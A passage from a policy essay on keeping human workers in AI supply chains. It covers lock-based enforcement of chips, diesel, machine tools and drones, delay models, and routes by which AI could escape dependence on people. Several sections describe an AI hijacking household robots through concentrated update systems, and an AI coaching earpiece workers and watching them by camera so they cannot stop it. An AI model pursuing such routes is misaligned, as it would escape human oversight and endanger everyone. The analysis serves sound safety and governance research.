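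This kind of lock has some advantages. A large machine tool weighs many tons and costs several hundred thousand dollars, so thieves can't easily hide one or afford to ruin it. Owners also need the manufacturer for spare parts and repairs. But someone with enough skill can disable the sensor before the move or replace the control system, and independent repair firms have advertised unlocking services.

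There are no public figures on how many illegal moves the locks have stopped. Foreign machine tools have turned up in Russian weapons factories since 2022, though the reports rarely make clear whether these machines had locks. The locks also can't stop an owner from making missile parts without moving the machine, because they only detect when it is moved.

A theft during the war in Ukraine shows how a remote lock worked in practice. CNN reported in May 2022 that Russian troops had taken 27 farm machines, worth nearly $5 million, from a John Deere dealer in occupied Melitopol. The dealer tracked some of them to Chechnya, more than 700 miles away, and locked them remotely. The thieves couldn't drive the combine harvesters, but they could still sell the parts, and they were reportedly looking for someone who could bypass the lock.

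### Drone location locks

Consumer drones are much easier to move than machine tools, and there are far more of them. In January 2015 a drone made by the Chinese company DJI crashed on the White House lawn. DJI quickly released an update that kept its drones from flying within about 15 miles of central Washington. It later built a larger system of restricted zones around airports, prisons and power plants. In some zones pilots could accept responsibility and fly anyway, while in others DJI had to approve a request.

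The locks relied on satellite positioning and on software that DJI could update. Owners soon found ways around both. The Russian company CopterSafe sold modifications that removed the no-fly zones, and others sold software that did the same. Pilots could buy these without understanding how they worked. Meanwhile, police officers, firefighters and inspectors with permission to fly sometimes had to wait for DJI to unlock their drones.

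DJI dropped most of the system in the United States on January 13, 2025. Its app now shows maps from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and warns pilots about restricted areas, but they can dismiss the warning and take off. DJI argued that pilots should be responsible for their own flights, and that the authorities could now identify drones by the signals they must broadcast by law. DJI could make the change because American law had never required it to lock its drones.

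It is hard to say how much the change reduced safety. Brendan Schulman, who used to lead DJI's policy work, said there was substantial evidence that the locks had made aviation safer. But the Associated Press found that drones accounted for nearly two-thirds of the reported near misses involving airliners around the 30 busiest American airports in 2024, when the locks were still on. Those reports include drones from other makers, and pilots can misidentify objects seen from a fast-moving plane. There also might have been more near misses without the locks.

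The same problem appeared four days before the change, when a DJI drone hit a firefighting plane over Los Angeles, put a hole in its wing and grounded it for several days. The FAA had already banned drones near the fires. A lock can enforce a new restriction only once its data includes it, and a list of fires changes much faster than a list of airports.

### Why some rules were easier to enforce

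The table compares the four older cases on the features that seem to matter most. Machine tools and drones have no official price difference between uses, so for them the second column shows what a rule-breaker gains.

| Case | Gain from breaking the rule | Effort to convert | Number of owners | Cost of inspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaming chips | About $25,000 for each H100 replaced | Low to moderate | Millions | High, and mostly in another country |
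| Dyed diesel | 24.4 cents a gallon in federal tax | None | Millions | Very low |
| Machine tools | Access to a machine the buyer can't legally get | High | Thousands | Moderate, and mostly the manufacturer's job |
| Drones | Flights in closed airspace | Low | Hundreds of thousands in the United States | High without a broadcast signal |

Dyed diesel has as many owners as any of the others and is the easiest to convert to illegal use, since a driver only has to put it in the tank. The rule works anyway because the gain per gallon is small and checking is easy. The offense happens in trucks on public roads, where inspectors can stop the vehicle and check the fuel, so they don't need to watch every farmer. Farmers can buy as much dyed diesel as they like and use it freely on their own land.

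The chip rule, by contrast, sorted chips when the seller exported them and provided no good way to check the servers where they ended up. It also gave Nvidia a reason to build the strongest card that still counted as a gaming product, which was legal. The Chinese government had no interest in helping the United States find the rebuilt cards. A rule that sorts products at the point of sale works only if the buyer's government cooperates or the products differ in a way that a workshop can't undo.

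The locks on machine tools and drones use similar ideas, but the owners are very different. A machine tool maker has a few thousand customers, each of whom might need it for repairs next year, so it can ask questions before unlocking a machine. A drone maker has far too many customers to know them all, so its cheapest choice is to let everyone unlock their own drone, and the lock then does little more than warn them.

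### How household humanoids compare

The first test is how much someone gains by breaking the rule, and on that test household humanoids are closer to gaming chips than to diesel. In the hypothetical case of the contractor in the server hall, ten $20,000 humanoids did the work of about five technicians. If a technician costs $100,000 a year, each robot saves $50,000 a year and pays for itself in less than five months. A trucker who burns 15,000 gallons of dyed diesel a year would save about $3,700 in federal tax.

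A restraint would also need much larger penalties if inspectors rarely caught anyone. After paying for the robots, the contractor and the hall's operator would gain about $300,000 in the first year, ignoring electricity and repairs. If inspectors had a 50% chance of catching them that year, the fine would have to exceed $600,000 for the scheme to lose money on average. At a 1% chance, it would have to exceed $30 million, which most contractors could never pay.

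Household robots should be easy to convert to industrial work once the software is good enough. NEO, which 1X already plans to offer to industrial companies, fits in an ordinary van and might need only a new skill to start swapping cables. A lock triggered by movement, like the ones on machine tools, would be useless on a robot that walks around all day, so the maker would need a location lock like DJI's. As with drones, one person who broke the lock could sell the method to others.

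Special-purpose household robots are a much easier case, because turning a Husqvarna mower into a machine that repairs servers would cost any workshop at least as much as building a new server-repair machine.

Humanoid robots still have few enough owners that makers can keep track of most of them, as machine tool makers do. But if 1X meets its production target, there could be hundreds of thousands of humanoids within a few years, and by then a secondhand market would make the original sales records less useful.

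A government that wants makers to track buyers should therefore start while there are few buyers, and it should require any locks by law. DJI had fewer commercial reasons to drop its locks than 1X would have. Being able to fly near an airport makes a drone worth only a little more to most customers, but being able to work in a warehouse gives a household robot a second market.

How hard it is to inspect robots depends on where inspectors look. An inspector who saw a robot folding laundry at home couldn't tell what it had done the night before. Checking a data center under a site rule is much more like stopping a truck, because any humanoid there without a license breaks the rule.

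A government could also mark robots the way it marks fuel, for example with a permanent color on every exempt robot. A mark could help in unlisted places such as a small server room, where an inspector would otherwise have to ask for documents. It would add little at listed sites, because any unlicensed robot is illegal there.

A site rule also wouldn't need to catch everyone. If hidden robots did 5% of the repair work in AI data centers, AI would still depend on people for the other 95%. Tax collectors accept a similar amount of cheating on diesel. But even a few hidden robots would matter if they were learning a job that no robot could do before, so inspectors should care more about one robot practicing on an etching machine than about a hundred carrying boxes.

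Unlike red diesel burned in tractors, exempt products can sometimes improve restricted ones. Gaming chips did this long before the export controls. In 2012 three researchers at the University of Toronto used two Nvidia gaming cards to train AlexNet, the image recognition program that helped start the current AI boom, in less than a week. Gamers had paid for most of the development of those chips. No smuggler or workshop was involved, and a rule about where people could use gaming cards would not have stopped Nvidia from spending its gaming profits on AI chips.

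## How much time would a targeted restraint buy?

Nobody seems to have estimated how long a targeted restraint would delay self-sufficient AI. The delay would depend on the fastest way around the rule. For now, that is more likely to be through a country that hasn't joined than through a fleet of household robots, so without China the restraint might cause little delay, however strictly other countries enforced it.

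### A formula for the delay

The delay D is the difference between two dates:

D = T_rule − T_free

T_free is the date when self-sufficient AI would arrive with no rule, and T_rule is the date when it would arrive under one. There are at least four ways around a targeted restraint, and an AI would need only one of them, so T_rule is the earliest of four dates:

T_rule = min(T_evasion, T_seizure, T_abroad, T_other)

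- **Evasion:** companies secretly automate listed sites, or build new ones that aren't on the list.
- **Seizure:** an AI hijacks exempt robots, or a government requisitions them in an emergency and sends them to restricted sites.
- **Abroad:** countries outside the rule automate their own AI supply chains.
- **Other technologies:** an AI develops something that needs no robots, such as the small self-replicating machines that Cotra and Lee discussed.

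All the dates in the following example are invented. Suppose that self-sufficient AI would arrive in 2036 without a rule.

| Route | Invented date under the rule |
|---|---|
| Countries outside the rule | 2038 |
| Seizure of exempt robots | 2040 |
| Evasion at listed sites | 2042 |
| Technologies that need no robots | 2045 |

The rule adds a delay of two years, because the countries outside it get there in 2038. Hiring more inspectors might push evasion back to 2050, but the delay would still be two years. If those countries joined and their date moved to 2044, the delay would grow to four years, because seizure would then be the fastest route, in 2040.

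The same method can estimate how much delay would be lost by exempting household robots. While other countries remain outside, banning household humanoids would gain nothing in this example, since 2038 would still be the earliest date. Once those countries joined, a ban that closed off seizure would move the earliest date from 2040 to 2042, so the exemption would shorten the delay by two years. Spillover could increase that loss, because skills that robots learn in homes might also bring forward the dates for evasion and for other countries.

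Each date is a guess with a wide range, and having several routes makes an early failure more likely. If each of the four routes had an independent 20% chance of opening before 2038, the chance that at least one would open by then would be 1 − 0.8⁴, or about 59%. The routes aren't independent, since better robot software would speed up several at once, so the true figure would be somewhat lower. It may also be hard to tell when the date has passed. Cotra expects a period in which robots do most of the work and nobody is sure how replaceable the remaining people are.

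### When self-sufficient AI might arrive

In January 2026 Cotra wrote that self-sufficient AI might exist within five years and was more likely than not to exist within ten. Lee puts the chance that it will exist within twenty years at less than 10%, and the chance that it never will at 10 to 20%. In their *Asterisk* conversation, the two traced this gap to disagreements about robot bodies, unwritten knowledge and numbers.

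Cotra thinks that robots' main weakness is their software, as it was for self-driving cars. Factories already make humanoids by the tens of thousands, so an AI that could control them well would already have bodies to use. Lee thinks the bodies are also inadequate. A human hand has many touch sensors and can apply exactly the right force, and a human body can work for decades, while a robot may need repairs after a few days. Lee expects that once someone builds a robot with all the abilities of a person, it will take another 10 to 20 years to produce 100 million or more that are cheap and easy to repair.

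Lee bases this mostly on how slowly earlier robots spread. Starship's delivery robots seemed to work well when he saw them six years before the conversation, and they still aren't everywhere. Waymo's self-driving software handled about 99% of situations a decade ago, but the company needed years to deal with the rest. These comparisons are fair for a company that has to satisfy customers and regulators, but less informative about an AI that has lost its human workers and would accept frequent accidents.

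Unwritten knowledge matters most in fabs. Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears, leaving the machines and textbooks behind, and thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart production. Thousands of people in Taiwan know which settings a particular machine needs and what goes wrong without those settings. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on this knowledge because automating the work is profitable, and that future AI may learn well enough to work out the rest by experiment.

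Her second reply depends on AI research speeding up first. In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra expects AI to be able to do AI research without people, even if badly, within a couple of years. A couple of years later it would reach what she calls parity, when removing the AIs would slow research more than removing the people would. Within another year, people would only get in the way. She thinks the resulting systems could learn physical skills from a tiny fraction of the data that today's systems need. If so, keeping robots from practicing in fabs would protect people for less time.

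The disagreement about numbers is partly about how good each robot has to be. Lee points out that if an AI needed only a thousand bodies, it could make do with robots that broke down every week. He thinks it needs tens of millions, in which case repairing them would become a huge industry. But he accepts that large numbers of cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could do most jobs if somebody redesigned the machines they work on, for instance with bigger knobs.

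### What each forecast means for the restraint

If Cotra is right about software, a single improvement in AI could make many existing robots useful at once. A rule already in force might then be the main thing keeping those robots out of fabs and data centers, though an AI that capable would also be better at finding ways around the rule.

If Lee is right, worn-out motors and unwritten knowledge will keep AI dependent on people for decades, so a targeted restraint would add little for now. It would work better in that case, though, because an AI that can learn fab maintenance only through long practice is easy to hold back by denying it the practice. If Lee is wrong, the restraint would be more useful but harder to maintain.

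The effect of a delay depends heavily on the forecast. For a rough calculation, suppose self-sufficient AI has the same chance of arriving each year, and take Cotra's forecast as exactly 50% within ten years and Lee's as 10% within twenty. A three-year delay would reduce the chance of arrival within ten years from 50% to 38% on Cotra's forecast, but only from about 5% to just under 4% on Lee's.

Cotra also doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks will delay automation in the AI industry by more than a couple of years once the technology is ready. One of her reasons is that the industry isn't highly regulated. A targeted restraint would change that, so her estimate isn't a forecast of what such a rule could achieve. Another of her reasons would still apply, which is that an AI company can take over a supplier's work if the supplier is slow to automate. The company's new plant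 might not be on the government's list.

Cotra and Lee largely agree on what would change their minds. Lee would take a rapid rise in the number of humanoids as an early warning that he is wrong, even if the robots aren't very good. Cotra would like someone to map the whole supply chain and track how many people it needs.

Humanoid shipments have started to rise quickly. The market research firm Counterpoint Research counted more than 38,000 humanoids shipped in the first nine months of 2026, according to DIGITIMES's *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊* (2026), compared with 16,000 installed in all of 2025. By Lee's own test, this growth should count against his forecast. It is still weak evidence, because more than 60% of the humanoids shipped in the first half of the year went to entertainment, research and data collection (Counterpoint Research, 2026), and we can learn little from those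 uses about whether robots can replace technicians.

### How quickly robots could multiply

Once robots can build more robots without people, their numbers could grow very fast. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note that its publisher calls rough, divides this growth into three stages. In the first, people do the physical work, following instructions from AI. In the second, robots replace the people and run factories that make more robots. In the third, extremely small machines do the building, and their size lets them copy themselves faster.

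Forethought estimates that AI could raise physical output about tenfold by directing human workers. Constant advice might make workers twice as productive, and better management might triple the output of whole firms. Office workers who had lost their jobs to AI could double the manual workforce. Multiplying these gives twelve, which Forethought rounds down to ten.

Forethought estimates that the robot factories would at first double the number of robots in about a year, whereas the most recent doubling took six years. One of its methods starts from American manufacturing, which each year produces goods worth about half as much as its buildings and machines. If all that output were new buildings and machines, the stock would double in two years. Running the factories day and night under better management could shorten this to one year.

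The other method estimates how soon a humanoid robot could pay for itself. Forethought assumes a robot that costs $100,000 and does six times the work of a person earning $40,000 a year, because it works faster and around the clock. It would earn back its price in five months. The cost of rapid factory construction lengthens the payback time to between one and two years, but cheap AI labor in engineering and management then shortens it to about one year.

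Both methods assume that AI can already control robots as well as people control their own bodies, and the second assumes robots that match people at every physical task, which is much of what Lee disputes. Forethought's main text suggests about a year, but its appendix ends by suggesting a few years. The slower figure has better historical support, since solar panels, smartphones and electric cars each doubled about every two years when demand was strong.

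Growth would then speed up as robots became cheaper to make. Based on learning curves in other industries, Forethought expects one to five doublings before the growth rate itself doubles. It uses animal reproduction to estimate an upper limit on speed. Fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks, so Forethought suggests that robots might eventually do so in days or weeks.

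A targeted restraint would buy the most time by slowing the early doublings of the number of robots. Suppose there are 100,000 capable robots at the start and AI needs 20 million to replace its human workers, which takes between seven and eight doublings. If the first three doublings take a year each, and each later set of three takes half as long as the one before, the process takes about five years. If people still had to assemble the robots, and this stretched the first three doublings to two years each with the same speed-up afterwards, it would take about ten. Under these assumptions, a restraint that listed robot factories could buy about five years, provided the list covered nearly all of them.

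### Would workers directed by AI still be a check?

Forethought's first stage requires no new robots, so a rule about robots wouldn't prevent it. People with cameras and earpieces, like those Cotra and Lee discussed, would be enough. Daniel Kokotajlo's account of how a robot economy might begin includes a similar step, according to an interview summary by Luisa Rodriguez. Superintelligent AI would use phones to coach unskilled workers through construction jobs.

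These workers would still be an obstacle to an AI that wanted to kill everyone and survive, but they would be much less able to stop one from taking control. Today a fab whose technicians refuse to work can't easily replace them, because training takes years. If an AI gives workers the knowledge they need through the earpiece, almost anyone can take over the job. The workers might not know what they are building, because each receives only the next instruction. The cameras would also help an AI notice if the workers started planning to stop work.

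There could also be fewer workers. If AI direction made each worker six times as productive, using Forethought's figures for workers and firms, 5 million people could produce what 30 million do now. Lee hopes people wouldn't put up with such an arrangement. But it could arrive gradually, as a tool that makes a difficult job easier, and there might be no clear moment to object.

The cameras could also teach robots the work. Figure reported in September 2026 that its humanoids completed 56% of trials of whole household tasks in 30 unfamiliar homes, while a model trained without Figure's recordings of human behavior completed 9% (Salvador, 2026, *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*). Those tasks were chores such as folding towels, and recordings might help less with fab maintenance. Still, a fab that kept robots out but recorded its technicians' every movement would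 give away much of the unwritten knowledge that Lee counts on.

A site rule could address this by requiring technicians to know the work themselves. Inspectors could switch off the earpieces for a day and see whether repairs continued. Unlike sending everyone home, this drill would give the AI no practice at running the site alone. The rule could also limit the use of workplace recordings to train robots. Both measures would sacrifice some of the productivity expected from AI direction, and companies would probably resist them more than a limit on robots they don't yet own.

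### How many exempt robots could an AI seize?

The reserve of household robots can be compared with the listed sites' workforce in a simple formula:

reserve share = H × f × k / W

H is the number of household humanoids in use, f is the share fit for industrial work, k is the number of workers each one replaces, and W is the workforce of the listed sites.

Only H has much data behind it, and the counts disagree. For the first half of 2026, ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) gives worldwide estimates of 19,100 and more than 22,000 humanoids, while a Chinese industry alliance claims over 30,000 from Chinese companies alone. Based on Counterpoint's figures, companies shipped or installed about 54,000 humanoids from January 2025 through September 2026.

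Very few of these are in homes. In Counterpoint's breakdown for the first half of 2026, more than 60% went to entertainment, research and data collection, 19% to service and guidance, 13% to manufacturing and 5% to logistics. That leaves less than 3% for homes and everything else. If 3% of all 54,000 went to homes, there would be about 1,600 household humanoids.

Many of those household robots would be useless in a fab. China Daily's *Robotics companies eye homes as potential market* (2026) describes one that is 88 centimeters tall, weighs 15 kilograms and fits in a backpack. Software limits them more than size does. Stanford's *AI Index 2026* put robots' success rate at household tasks in real homes at about 12%, according to National Business Daily's *人形机器人出货量激增却难进家门* (2026). Figure reported 56% a few months later, but for its own robots and tasks. The estimate here assumes 10% of today's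 household humanoids could do industrial work, which is probably too high.

For k, suppose a robot works 7,000 hours a year at three-fifths of a technician's speed, as in the earlier examples, so it does the work of about two people. For W, suppose the 1,200 data centers on the hypothetical list have 100 hands-on workers each, the 100 chip plants have 2,000 each, and the 150 humanoid factories have 500 each. The total is about 400,000 workers, though nobody appears to have published a real count.

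The growth scenario comes from IDC, another market research firm. *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026) forecasts that humanoid shipments will rise from just over 18,000 in 2025 to more than 510,000 a year by 2030. If shipments grow steadily between those figures, they will total about a million robots by the end of 2030. The table assumes that half of the household ones would be fit for industrial work by then and that none have worn out.

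| Date | Share in homes | Household humanoids | Workers they could replace | Share of 400,000 workers at listed sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of September 2026 | 3% | 1,600 | 320 | Less than 0.1% |
| End of 2030 | 3% | 30,000 | 30,000 | 7.5% |
| End of 2030 | 20% | 200,000 | 200,000 | 50% |

The reserve is negligible today and could become serious by 2030 only if homes take a much larger share of sales. National Business Daily reports that the chairman of Ecovacs, the robot vacuum maker, expects humanoids to enter homes in three to five years, and cites analysts who don't expect widespread household use until after 2030. A share of 20% by the end of 2030 is therefore on the high side.

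The total could still be higher than the scenario implies, because forecasts for humanoids have recently been too low. At the start of 2026, Morgan Stanley expected 14,000 shipments in China that year. It then doubled its forecast to 28,000 and later raised it to 50,000, according to an article carried by the Shanghai Stock Exchange (2026). But most of those robots haven't yet shown that they can do useful work.

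Even 200,000 replacement workers would be only 1% of 20 million, the low end of Cotra's guess for how many workers AI now needs. An AI with that many robots might keep its data centers and fabs going for a while, but it couldn't also run the mines, the grid and the chemical plants that supply them. The danger from the reserve depends on how far companies have automated the work that the restraint doesn't cover.

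Most of the robots also aren't in homes. DIGITIMES attributes recent growth mainly to shops, theme parks and public venues, which a targeted restraint would also leave unrestricted. If half of the humanoids in the 2030 scenario could do industrial work, they could replace a million people, more than twice the workforce of the listed sites. Ending the household exemption would remove only a small part of this potential workforce.

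An AI would need to take control of the robots before it could use them, and the industry's concentration might make that easier. AgiBot and Unitree, both Chinese, made about three-quarters of the humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026. Anyone who captured the two companies' update systems might therefore reach most of the world's humanoids. The security rules that RAND proposes would reduce this risk more than a ban on household sales would.

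A government could also requisition robots without hacking anything. If war or disease kept technicians away from its fabs, it might suspend the restraint and send in humanoids from shops and care homes. This could be sensible at the time, but the robots would practice fab work, and the recordings they made would remain after the emergency ended.

### Which countries would have to join?

A rule on chips would need only a few member countries. The most important are Taiwan, where TSMC makes most advanced logic chips; South Korea, where Samsung and SK Hynix are based; and the Netherlands, where ASML is based. The United States has Micron, Intel and many of the largest AI companies and data centers. Japan would matter too, because its companies make much of the other equipment that fabs use.

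A rule on robot factories would need China's cooperation above all. Estimates of China's share of humanoid shipments in the first half of 2026 range from 77.9% (TechNode, *China accounts for 77.9% of global humanoid robot shipments in H1*, 2026) to over 97% (TechNode, *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments*, 2026). American companies are far behind. Figure and Tesla each shipped at most a few hundred humanoids in 2025 (Fortune, 2026). Tesla has since begun producing its Optimus humanoid in California and could ship it to customers in 2027 (Owens, *Tesla begins humanoid production in California*, 2026).

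China is also the country most able to build its own AI supply chain outside the rule. AgiBot plans to use robots in chip packaging and testing, according to the Shanghai government's *Humanoid robots to see 'large-scale deployment'* (2026). AgiBot took about four months to set up its first factory workstation, but only one to two weeks to copy it elsewhere. Packaging and testing are easier to automate than rebuilding an etching machine. But if harder jobs follow the same pattern, a country outside the rule could spend years automating its first fab and then convert the others quickly.

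The main political objection is that restraint would hand the lead to rivals. Forethought argues that if growth is fast, a nation ahead in AI and robotics could soon gain a decisive economic and military advantage. For the same reason, Kokotajlo expects enormous pressure to be the first to build a robot economy. A government that believed this would expect to lose the race if it adopted restraint unilaterally.

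How much of a lead the restraint would sacrifice depends on whether labor limits production. Lee doubts that a fab would make chips dramatically faster without people, in which case keeping its technicians would cost little beyond their wages. Cotra replies that the real gain would come from building more fabs, because TSMC isn't expanding production fast enough to meet the demand she expects. Clara Collier, who interviewed them, points out that plans to bring chipmaking back to the United States keep running into a shortage of trained workers. If that shortage is what holds back new fabs, the restraint would be the biggest setback for a country trying to build a chip industry at home. Training more technicians would reduce the setback, but it takes years.

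Supporters of a restraint can answer that rivals need the chips too. If Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands, Japan and the United States kept people working in their fabs and equipment factories, an AI in a country that bought from them would still depend on those people, however many robots it had. The five could also refuse to sell to countries that automated their own sites. So a few governments could preserve some of AI's dependence on people without a worldwide treaty.

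That answer holds until rivals can replace the imports. China is already replacing foreign AI chips with its own, and a threat to cut off the rest would give it another reason to do so. The chips already in its data centers would also keep working for years. The choke points might therefore provide enough time to negotiate with China, but they are a poor substitute for its agreement.

China would have some reason to agree, because an AI that no longer needed people would be as dangerous to the Chinese government as to any other. A government confident of controlling its own AI might not be persuaded, though. China would give up less with the exemption, because about four-fifths of the humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026 went to entertainment, research, data collection, shops and other services. Those uses would remain unrestricted, as would most car plants and warehouses.

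The rule on robot factories would be the hardest part to accept. It would keep people on the assembly lines of an industry that China dominates and its government heavily supports. Chinese companies would want proof that Tesla and Figure were keeping people on their assembly lines too.
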